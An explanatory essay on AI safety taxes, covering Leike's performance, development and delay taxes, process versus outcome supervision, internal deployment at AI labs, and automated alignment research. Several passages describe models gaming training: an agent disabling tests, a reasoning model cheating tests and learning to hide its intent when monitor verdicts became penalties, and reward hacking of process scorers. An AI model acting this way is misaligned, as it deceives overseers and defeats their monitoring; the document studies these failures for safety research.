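# Safety taxes in internal AI research and in commercial products

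## What is a safety tax, and what is internal deployment?

A safety tax is the extra cost of a safe AI system over an otherwise similar one without the safety measure. It is also called an alignment tax, and the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists the two terms as synonyms. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. This work takes staff time and computing power, and it sometimes makes the system less capable. The developer can absorb the cost, pass it on to customers, or avoid it by leaving out the safety measure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two broad responses. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuasion or by agreements among them, and the other is to find methods that reduce it.

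The leading AI companies (or "labs"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sell access to their models to customers, who can move to a rival if the product becomes slower or more expensive. They also use the models internally, increasingly for AI research. The same safety measure can be tolerable in one of these settings and ruinous in the other, so it helps to know exactly what kind of burden it imposes.

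### Three kinds of tax

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided alignment taxes into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post published in the weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

A safety measure imposes a performance tax on a capability if the safer model scores lower on that capability than the original model. For example, an image generator's filters might refuse a harmless request. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with cautious filters that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Leike counts this as a performance tax because the product did worse for those purposes than it could have.

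The tax can also be negative, meaning that the safety measure makes the system more useful or cheaper. Whether the tax appears positive or negative depends largely on the metric. When OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Yet people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Leike adds that this comparison does not account for content restrictions, which could carry a performance tax of their own.

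A development tax is the staff time, compute and data used to make a model safe. A familiar example is the wages of people who compare pairs of chatbot answers and mark the better one, so that the model can learn from their choices. Leike guesses that InstructGPT cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that effort would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so in principle the tax becomes a smaller share of the budget as models grow. In practice, Leike notes, a more expensive model justifies a larger alignment team.

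A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar delay before a sufficiently safe model can go into use. For example, a chatbot might be able to answer questions in March but not be released until September because its developer is still finishing the safety training. The delay comes from steps that must be done in order. A team collects prompts and example answers, trains the model on them, collects comparisons between its answers, trains it again and then tests the result with people. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time of the post, the company could produce a fairly good model within three months by reusing data and code. Leike did not expect such savings to last, because at some point the old techniques will stop working on more capable models, especially on tasks whose results people struggle to judge.

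### Turning lost performance into money

A drop of a few points on a benchmark is hard to compare with a budget, so Leike measures the tax as the extra inference compute (computing power spent on running a trained model) the safer model needs to get back from Z′ to Z. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%.

Best-of-*n* sampling is one way to use extra compute to improve a model's performance. The model produces *n* answers to the same task, and a scoring program or a second model picks the best. If the safer model needs best-of-2 on every task to match the original, it uses twice the compute, and the tax is 100%. A company that would have spent $1 million a month running the original model would spend $2 million a month on the safer one for work of the same quality.

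Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4, but only on 10% of its tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. This counts all four answers, although the original model would have had to produce one answer anyway. Counting only the three extra answers gives 30%, as the average compute per task confirms:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

Only the lower figure is consistent with the best-of-2 example, which counts just the second answer as extra. A tax of 40% would be correct for a system that first makes one ordinary attempt at every task, discards the failed attempts, and draws four new answers for each of them.

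The conversion works only where extra sampling can recover the lost performance. If a model has been trained to refuse a request, asking it four times may produce four refusals. The simple arithmetic also leaves out the cost of scoring the answers, and it covers only running costs, not development spending or delay.

### Supervision and monitoring

Many safety measures consist of checking a model's work, and the effort they take depends on how much of the work somebody has to check. During training, a developer can judge or reward only the final result, which is called outcome supervision, or the steps the model took to reach it, which is called process supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) describes outcome supervision as giving only a total reward for the trajectory, the full record of a model's steps on one task, and process supervision as giving a reward for every step.

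Suppose the task is to simplify the fraction 16/64, and the model writes:

1. The digit 6 appears above and below the line, so cross it out in both places.
2. What remains is 1/4.

The answer is right, because 16/64 does equal 1/4, but the first step, crossing out the shared digit, is nonsense. Doing the same to 15/54 also gives 1/4, when the true value is 5/18. Outcome supervision compares the final answer with the answer key and gives full marks, so training strengthens a bad habit. Process supervision marks the first step wrong.

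In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) use "trace error" to mean a correct final answer with at least one wrong step on the way to it. They made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, using grade-school arithmetic problems. They counted trace errors separately because they are hard to catch. A program can discard every solution with a wrong answer, but someone has to read and understand a solution to find a wrong step behind a right answer.

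Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) extended the comparison to harder mathematics in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They paid people to label each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral covering steps that were misleading or unhelpful but technically valid. The process supervision stopped at the first wrong step, which would be line 1 in the 16/64 example. The researchers then used the labels to train a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the labellers' verdicts and can score new solutions without the labellers' help. In mathematics the method also improved the share of correct final answers, which OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) described as a negative alignment tax.

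The distinction also applies to AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools. If a coding agent's job is to make a program pass its tests, outcome supervision rewards it when the tests pass. An agent that disables the tests gets the same reward as one that fixes the program, unless someone checks what it did.

A monitor, often a second language model, checks a model's actions and, where possible, its written reasoning during use or training. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o monitored a newer model during its training on coding tasks. GPT-4o received the newer model's reasoning, intermediate actions and final output, and flagged attempts to cheat the tests. It caught far more cheating when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the newer model often wrote its plan to cheat in plain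 English. When the newer model found two tricks that worked in nearly all of its training tasks, staff fixed the faults that allowed them, and the rate of cheating dropped.

Monitoring can thus happen during training and still differ from supervision, because the two use the verdict differently. A monitor's alarm goes to people, or to a rule that blocks the action, and the model learns nothing from it directly. In supervision, the verdict becomes part of the reward and changes the model. The same judge could serve either purpose, but the results may differ a great deal. When OpenAI turned the monitor's verdicts into penalties, the model cheated somewhat less but learned to hide its intent.

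Safety taxes also differ in timing. Process supervision is mainly a development tax, which a lab incurs while it trains a model. Monitoring a model in use adds to the cost of every task while the monitor is on.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that develops it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to systems available only to the developing organisation. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition but also excludes systems still under construction, because a deployed system is already performing tasks and producing value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) objects to the word "exclusively" in such definitions, because it leaves out models that customers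 can also buy, which may be doing sensitive work inside the lab, such as producing training data for their successors. The wider definition is more useful for questions of cost, since it allows a single model to have one safety tax as a product and another when used for internal research.

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. In August 2026, Anthropic also described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic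 sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

An internal system may also have different safeguards. Kwon and Casper point out that labs often use "helpful-only" versions in research, which comply with any request, because the users are employees and refusals would get in their way. This removes one performance tax that a public product has. But an internal system may be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do, so the lab has more reason to monitor it.

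Writing code is the most familiar internal use. By the time Kwon and Casper were writing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90 percent of the company's code. Models also prepare and start experiments, watch for faults and analyse the results. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of OpenAI's researchers, who used the company's coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug Codex's own training. Models help evaluate other models by inventing test situations and looking for ways to provoke bad behaviour, and they do alignment research. Charnock and colleagues also list producing training data and maintaining the lab's computing infrastructure.

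Automated alignment research is alignment research done largely by AI systems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. The agents repeatedly proposed and tested ideas, and they did better than human researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce one fault at a time, such as deception or flattery of the user. Their best methods could beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and a single attempt. The experimenters in effect limited the performance tax by rejecting any method that significantly lowered the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

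Capability research aims to make models more capable, for example by generating data to train a stronger model or debugging that model's training run. Searching a new model for signs of deception is alignment research, as is the work of the agents just described. Writing code and running experiments can be either, depending on the project. The same agent might write a training script for a more powerful coding model, which is capability research, and then a script that tests whether that model sabotages its tasks, which is alignment research.

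The two also differ in how easily anyone can check the results. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that capability researchers can usually measure their progress by training a model, running a benchmark and adjusting. Alignment researchers want to know whether a model would do harm in a situation where it could, but they cannot safely create that situation. They rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and somebody then has to judge how much these prove. In the early stages of automation that the paper describes, agents run the experiments, while people set the targets and make that final judgement.

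Leike's argument that work inside a lab can bear a higher performance tax is about alignment research, where he thinks progress should not be a competition. It does not necessarily apply to a lab that uses AI to build its next product faster than its rivals. Some projects are both alignment research and product development. InstructGPT, for example, was alignment work, and most of OpenAI's customers preferred it to an unaligned model of similar size.

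## Why might a lab's own research bear a higher tax than a product?

In Leike's argument, companies that sell language models begin with pretrained models of roughly equal ability. If a safety measure makes one company's model worse at drafting contracts, customers who need contracts can go to a rival that skipped the measure. A business can easily switch models if it uses them through an API, a connection through which its own software sends requests. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike concludes that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. A monopolist would dislike the tax too, since weaker models are worth less to customers and delays reduce sales, but a company with competitors also risks losing its customers altogether.

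A lab doesn't sell the alignment research its AI does for internal use. For example, an agent that searches a new model for signs of deception reports to the lab's own staff, and Leike thinks labs should share such findings freely because everyone benefits from better-aligned AI. If a safer agent needs far more compute to reach the same findings, the lab pays more but doesn't lose business to a rival. Leike therefore suggests that a performance tax of 10x or even 100x could be acceptable, "depending on how the numbers shake out".

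Leike is much less relaxed about delay than about running costs. A lab needs a method for aligning a model by the time it has the model. If alignment research falls behind, developers would have to slow down or pause AI progress, which he calls a very difficult coordination problem. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* also argues for urgency, because alignment may need a lot of labour fast and human researchers are slow and few. Leike advises starting early and keeping development effort and delay as low as possible, even if the automated researchers are expensive to run.

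How expensive a lab's internal research models can be depends on how much work they have to do. Leike considers two possibilities: each generation of models might need a fixed amount of new alignment work, or researchers might find one solution that works for all later generations.

### Alignment work for every generation

Suppose the automated alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of the model's development cost before any tax. A tax of 1,000% adds ten times that amount, so the work now costs 11%. For any share *x* and tax *t*, the calculation is:

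cost after tax = *x* × (1 + *t*)

A 1,000% tax means *t* = 10, and a 10,000% tax, Leike's "100x", means *t* = 100.

| Alignment work before tax, as a share of development cost | Performance tax | Alignment work after tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000% | 10.1% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 11% |
| 5% | 1,000% | 55% |
| 1% | 10,000% | 101% |

A lab could bear a 100x tax on alignment work that would otherwise cost 0.1% of the model's development budget, since the total would be about 10% of that budget. If the untaxed work cost 1%, the lab would spend more on aligning the model than on developing it. The claim that a lab could bear a 10x tax is easier to defend, but if the untaxed work cost 5%, the total would still be more than half the development cost.

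If a lab has a fixed budget, the highest tax it can bear is the budget divided by *x*, minus one. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, suggests 25% as a possible minimum share of compute for safety research. A lab that spent 25% of its development cost on automated alignment work could bear a tax of 2,400% on work that started at 1% of that cost, but only 400% on work that started at 5%.

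Real values of *x* are scarce. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute in one week of July 2026, and that AI-driven research took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 6% is too high for *x* because it includes safety work led by people. If AI-driven research also took 12% of the safety compute, *x* would be about 0.7% of research compute. A 10x tax would raise that to 8%, and a 100x tax to 73%. If AI agents later did half of the safety work, and total safety compute before tax stayed the same, *x* would be 3% and a 10x tax would raise it to 33%. So a lab can tolerate less of a tax as it automates more of its alignment research, unless that research also comes to need less compute.

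A single research project costs so little that a lab could afford almost any safety tax on it. MEXC's *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* describes a project in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked for a total of 800 hours on training a strong model with a weak supervisor, and puts the compute cost at $18,000. Even a 100x tax on the full amount would bring it to about $1.8 million. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A thousand such projects at the 100x rate, however, would cost about a third of that quarter's spending.

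The same multiplication weakens Leike's claim about markets. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* points out that a 100x tax on 0.1% of an AI system's actions is roughly a 10% tax on the whole system. A company could use an expensive, heavily checked agent for a major database migration and an ordinary one for everything else. If it can narrow the dangerous share to 0.01% of actions, the overall tax drops to about 1%, and a product might remain competitive. But it is hard to know beforehand which actions are dangerous. The essay counts the development of frontier models among the critical tasks, so a lab may be able to safely exempt fewer actions from heavy checking in its own research than in a customer's spreadsheet.

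Leike says the 11% figure holds only if the performance tax on the next generation of models is not much higher than on the current one. Otherwise the taxes compound, because today's aligned model does the alignment research for its successor, which then does the research for the model after that. Suppose the tax multiplier doubles each generation, so that a given piece of work costs 2 times as much in the first generation, 4 times in the second and 8 times in the third. Work that would have cost 1% before tax costs 64% in the sixth generation and 128% in the seventh. With a steady multiplier of 2, it would have stayed at 2%. Cheaper computing and larger development budgets would offset some of the growth, but to cancel it they would have to keep pace with a doubling every generation.

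Mistakes can be passed on in the same way. In the research programme that Bowkis and colleagues describe, each agent helps provide evidence that its successor is not scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The successor then helps assess the next model. An unnoticed error in the first assessment could therefore affect all the later ones. This is a reason to accept a high tax on early alignment research, provided the money buys checks that catch such errors.

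### A solution found once

Leike's other possibility is an alignment method that keeps working however capable the models become. The lab, or humanity as a whole, would then pay for the discovery only once. That would be affordable if the total cost, including the tax, is less than the money people could raise before it is too late.

Suppose a lab could raise $10 billion for research that would cost $50 million without a tax. A 100x tax raises the cost to $5.05 billion, which the lab can still afford. Leike says that in such a case the tax matters little for the outcome unless the untaxed cost is very close to the available money, and that reducing the tax mostly saves money. That is right for small taxes, but not for the large ones he has in mind. With a 100x tax, the lab can't afford the research once its untaxed cost exceeds about 1% of the available money, or $99 million in this example.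 With a 10x tax, the limit is about 9%.

Nobody knows in advance how much a discovery would cost without a safety tax, or whether there is a solution to find. A method might also work indefinitely but reduce the performance of every model that uses it. The lab would then pay for the discovery once, but the performance tax would recur with each model, and in a product it would again be subject to market pressure.

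### When a compute tax becomes a delay

Leike's calculations are in money and assume that a lab can buy more computing power when it needs it. In practice, the supply is close to fixed in the short run. Gan quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. According to the filing, demand has historically exceeded capacity, and the company contracts for most of its compute well in advance.

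If a piece of alignment work would take 1% of a lab's compute for one month without a tax, then under a 1,000% tax the lab can either give it 11% and finish on time, or leave it at 1% and take eleven months. Under a 10,000% tax, the work would take more than a month even on all of the lab's compute, and about ten months on a tenth of it. Leike's argument allows for added expense but not for delay, and a tax this large causes delay.

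This arithmetic is too pessimistic where research also depends on experiments, because a performance tax raises the cost of running the AI researcher and leaves the cost of a given experiment alone. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here "labour" includes work done by AI systems, and "compute" means the computing power used for experiments. Suppose AI does all the labour, and a 10x tax cuts it to an eleventh but leaves compute unchanged. Progress then falls to about 27% of its former speed, so a month's work takes a little under four months, rather than the eleven it would take if progress depended on labour alone. With a 100x tax, it takes almost thirteen months. The formula describes progress in AI software generally, and alignment research may depend less on experiments,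 in which case the tax would slow it more.

If the lab does find the extra compute, it has to take it from another use. Gan models a lab that divides its compute between capability research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Capability research takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. Taking extra safety compute from customers gives them less service but leaves that schedule unchanged, while taking it from capability research slows the schedule. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so a lab that halves its capability compute still moves at about 71% of its former pace. It finishes 4.1 months late, rather than 7.5, because the lab's total compute grows and the slowed lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages. A 10x tax on alignment work that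 uses 1% of the lab's compute would require about ten more percentage points. By the same formula, taking them from capability research would delay the lab by roughly 1.3 months.

These figures depend on the assumed square root and on invented starting shares, but they show a difference that matters for Leike's argument. A delay in alignment research lets capabilities get further ahead, while a delay in capability research gives alignment time to catch up. The lab may resent a delay in capability research, and in Gan's model that delay also prolongs the lab's exposure to the dangers of each stage, but it is not the delay Leike warns about.

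Some safety measures slow work down no matter how many chips a lab has. Best-of-4 sampling imposes a 300% tax if the lab uses it on every task, but the model can produce all four answers at once. A model that must write out its reasoning at four times the length also uses about four times the compute, but it has to write the words in sequence. An agent that must stop for a check before every action also has to work in sequence. Leike's conversion of lost performance into extra compute would give these measures similar taxes, although best-of-4 sampling adds little delay and the others could turn a one-week task into a month's work. For internal research, a lab should prefer safety measures that it can run in parallel, even if they use more compute.

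*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* gives an example in which 1.5 million AI researchers work for 15 months. After a 100x tax, the same compute would support about 15,000, which is still a very large research department. But 15,000 researchers cannot get the result of a three-month training run in a week, or design a second experiment around findings that the first has not yet produced.

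The work that isn't automated also sets a minimum time for a project. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike said that 99% or 99.9% of tasks would have to be automated to get a really large increase in research output. If 1% of the work remains at human speed, output can grow at most a hundredfold. For example, if a project would take people 100 working days and AI does 99 days' worth of the work a thousand times faster, the project takes about 1.1 days, one of which is human work. A safety measure that made the AI ten times slower would raise the total to about two days, and one that made it a hundred times slower would raise it to almost eleven. A moderate slowdown of very fast automated researchers therefore adds less calendar time than one would expect, because human work already took up most of the project.

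Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* similarly guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole would require researchers to do their sequential work about five times faster.

### A tax that changes with capability

So far the tax has been a fixed number or one that grows steadily. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets it vary with the technology's capability. Each level of capability requires some level of safety to avert the danger. Cotton-Barratt measures both by the money or researcher time invested so far, and the required safety tax is the ratio of safety investment to capability investment. A 10% tax means $10 invested in safety for every $100 invested in capability.

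This quantity is broader than Leike's performance tax. It resembles the last column of the table above, where a lab's alignment bill could be only 10.1% even if its agent had a 10,000% performance tax.

Leike's two possibilities appear here as different curves. Some problems are "once-and-done", like fire in buildings, which builders can largely avoid with fire-resistant materials, even in much larger buildings. For these problems, total safety investment levels off, so the tax falls as capability investment continues. Other problems are "ongoing", like computer security, where every change in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings. Many problems are a mixture. For example, error-correcting codes solve the problem of noisy signals but make every transmission slightly less efficient.

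Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak midway through a technology's development. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only the measures that remain necessary once researchers have worked out how to make it safe. In between, developers also have to pay for that research. To illustrate with made-up figures, capability investment of $1 billion might require $10 million of safety investment, a tax of 1%. At $10 billion the requirement might be $5 billion, or 50%, and at $100 billion it might be $10 billion, or 10%. The required safety total rises throughout, but developers must add about 55 cents of safety investment for each new dollar of capability investment between the first and second points, and less than 6 cents between the second and third.

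The height of the tax's peak probably matters most for whether developers manage to meet it. Cotton-Barratt thinks a tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to sustain, while one of 1,000x would take very serious coordination. A peak is also harder to meet if it is sudden or long. The level at which the tax finally settles matters too, because competition can erode any commitment to meet it over time. Each level of risk that people will accept has its own tax curve. For AI these curves may lie far apart, since nobody knows how hard the problem is, and a lab could believe it is doing enough for safety when it is well below the curve it needs.

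Cotton-Barratt guesses that the safety tax for AI will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. By then a lab would have capable automated researchers to help with the safety work. An earlier peak, when AI is just beginning to automate research, would be harder to manage because the lab would already need a lot of safety work while its automated researchers were still weak.

This automation has begun. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to AI (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October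 2026* (2026). Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, compared with METR's 80%, because the company would also have expanded its research compute to make use of the extra labour.

Faster capability progress leaves less time for alignment. If the time between model generations falls from twelve months to six, an alignment project that takes eleven months because of its safety tax no longer finishes before the next model arrives. The lab can speed the project up with more compute, but that compute is now especially valuable for capability research because AI agents can turn it into progress so quickly. If AI speeds up alignment research by the same factor, the problem largely disappears. If capability research speeds up first, the required safety tax rises just when the lab would lose the most by accepting it.

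The timing of safety work therefore matters, but sources disagree about it. In Gan's model, labs should spend heavily on safety at the start of the 18 months, because knowledge gained early reduces the danger at every later stage. AI Futures Project would rather slow development late, when the risk is greater and smarter AI systems can make better use of the extra time for alignment. Gan's result assumes that lessons from weaker models stay just as useful for stronger ones, and it can reverse if safety research becomes more productive fast enough as capabilities grow. A lab that expects its next models to be much better at alignment research has reason to save some compute for them.

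## What does process supervision cost, and what does it buy?

Leike's taxes of 10x and 100x are hypothetical. The tax for process supervision is better known, because researchers have compared models trained with and without it. Most of these experiments use mathematics, where a program can check the final answer and people can usually agree on whether a step is right.

### How a process reward model works

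The usual tool is a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution. A developer builds and uses one in four stages:

1. Split solutions into steps. The developer trains the model that solves the problems (the generator) to start a new line for each step. This takes little compute.
2. Label the steps. People read the solutions and judge each step up to the first mistake. This is the main development tax.
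3. Train the scorer. A language model learns to predict, after each step, how likely it is that the step is correct. This takes some compute, but much less than training a language model from nothing.
4. Use the scores. The developer can rank finished solutions and keep the best, which costs inference compute on every task. Or it can reward the generator for good steps in further training, which costs training compute and may teach the generator to please the scorer.

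Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. For the fraction 16/64, a solution that divides top and bottom by 16 might have steps scored at 0.98 and 0.97, which gives about 0.95. A solution that crosses out the sixes might have steps scored at 0.04 and 0.90, which gives 0.036, so it ranks far lower.

An outcome reward model learns to predict only whether the final answer is right. A program can produce its training labels by comparing answers with an answer key, so nobody has to read the solutions.

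Ranking can use a lot of compute. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 solutions to each problem, which by Leike's conversion is a tax of 9,500% over a single attempt. But ranking by outcome or taking a majority vote among the answers also requires the 96 solutions, so the added cost of process supervision is the labels.

### What the step labels bought

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their most outcome-based model learned only from whether its final answers were correct, while their most process-based model learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. They tried different ways of choosing among each model's 96 solutions, and measured both wrong answers and trace errors (correct answers reached through a wrong step).

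| Training | How the team chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Trace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

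The extra human effort made little difference to whether the model got answers right, but a large difference to its reasoning. In one trace error, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It reached the correct answer, 12, by stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

The process reward model in the last row needed 9,856 step labels, on 1,560 solutions, and seems to have performed little better than the outcome reward model in the row above. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is well within the noise, since the second figure could be as low as 0.5% if both raters had to see a mistake, or as high as 6.5% if only one did. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to judge steps without any step labels. Its judgments matched the human verdicts on steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers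 suspect that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to good answers.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems from the MATH dataset, a stronger model based on GPT-4, and about 80 times as many labels. They collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control questions and unfinished work, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Early on, the labellers judged several alternatives at every step and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. The team then ended the task at the first mistake and admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. It also began selecting solutions with wrong answers that the current reward model had scored highly. In a simulation,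 this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The resulting process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It outperformed the outcome reward model at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead widened as that number grew. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

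That comparison was not quite fair, because the two models had trained on different solutions. So the team ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers, and small models trained on identical solutions with different kinds of label. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think this is because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, while an outcome label does not. They also think Uesato's team saw so little difference in final answers because it had collected far fewer step labels, and a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

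Lightman and colleagues found that process supervision, which rewards reasoning that people endorse, also got more answers right. They called this result a negative alignment tax, and it gave developers a selfish reason to adopt the method.

But only the performance tax was negative. The development tax was about a million human judgements, whereas a program produced the rival method's labels at almost no cost. The experiment measured final answers, not how often the chosen reasoning was sound, so the safety benefit rested on argument. The team used the scores only to rank solutions and deliberately left out the next stage, rewarding the generator for its steps.

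### Why DeepSeek did without step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried that next stage and gave it up. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes training a reasoning model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and shifts towards the ones that earn a reward. It lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

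- It is hard to say what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may not be good enough, and people can't label at the scale required.
- The generator learns to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. The company must then retrain the scorer, which takes compute and complicates everything else.

DeepSeek found that process reward models rank finished solutions well, which is consistent with Lightman's result. In large-scale reinforcement learning, however, the benefit was small compared with the extra compute. The company added that its failure didn't prove that the approach can't work.

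Process supervision had a cheap alternative. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first version of R1, learned from rules that checked whether the final answer was right and whether the format was correct. Its single-attempt score on AIME 2024, an American competition exam, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek puts the cost of the reasoning training for R1-Zero and R1 together at $294,000, not counting the underlying model. At an invented price of 30 cents each, Lightman's labels would have cost about $326,000.

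A large lab can easily afford either sum, and it pays for a set of labels only once. DeepSeek's third reason is harder to solve with money, because the scorer needs retraining as the generator finds new ways to exploit its errors. But DeepSeek decided against process supervision in a field where it could check outcomes automatically, so its decision is weaker evidence about work that has no answer key.

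### Labels without labellers

Since Lightman and colleagues published their results in 2023, much of the work on process supervision has tried to eliminate the human labels. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) is an early example. The usual method is to stop a solution after a step, have the model finish it many times from there, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If 9 out of 10 attempts succeed, the step gets a high score.

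This uses inference compute instead of human time, and it also changes what the label means. In the 16/64 example, a model that has just crossed out the two sixes will write 1/4 every time, so the nonsensical step gets a perfect mark. These labels look like process supervision, but they reward any step that leads to a good result.

The problem is worse with agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it is often unclear whether a single action in an agent's task is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the task's outcome. The paper proposes replacing the learned scorer, where possible, with a program that checks each step against a declared contract. For example, a step that should return a list of dates fails if it returns a number. Nobody has to label the steps, and the model can't pass a type check by sounding persuasive, but a correctly formatted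 list of the wrong dates can still pass.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge steps without any step labels. The model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts about the steps, and predicts whether the outcome is correct. It earns a reward only for the prediction, but to predict well it has to notice bad steps, so it gets better at judging them. Something similar happened by accident in Uesato's experiment, and this method should work best under the same condition, when bad steps usually make the outcome wrong.

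Learned scorers also remain fragile. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing process reward models typically failed on mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models merely prompted to criticise each step. A prompted critic needs no step labels of its own, so part of the development tax becomes a running cost. *VeriGate* (2026) repeats DeepSeek's warning that a generator trained directly on a process reward model's scores can learn to exploit the reward model's quirks without reasoning any better.

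Process supervision has spread beyond mathematics, mostly as a way to check work. *BioPRM* (2026) applies it to laboratory protocols in biology. Its verifier judges every step, names the type of error, and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. Process supervision remains a reasonable way to check finished work, but it has not overcome DeepSeek's objections to using it as the main reward for training a powerful agent.

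### Rewarding foresight

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) address a weakness in ordinary reinforcement learning that better labels alone would not fix. Each step gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a plan in which an innocent-looking early step sets up an undeserved reward later. The researchers call this multi-step reward hacking, and an overseer can penalise it only if they notice it.

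MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what the agent maximises at each step:

ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval now

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how much a step will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer in advance.

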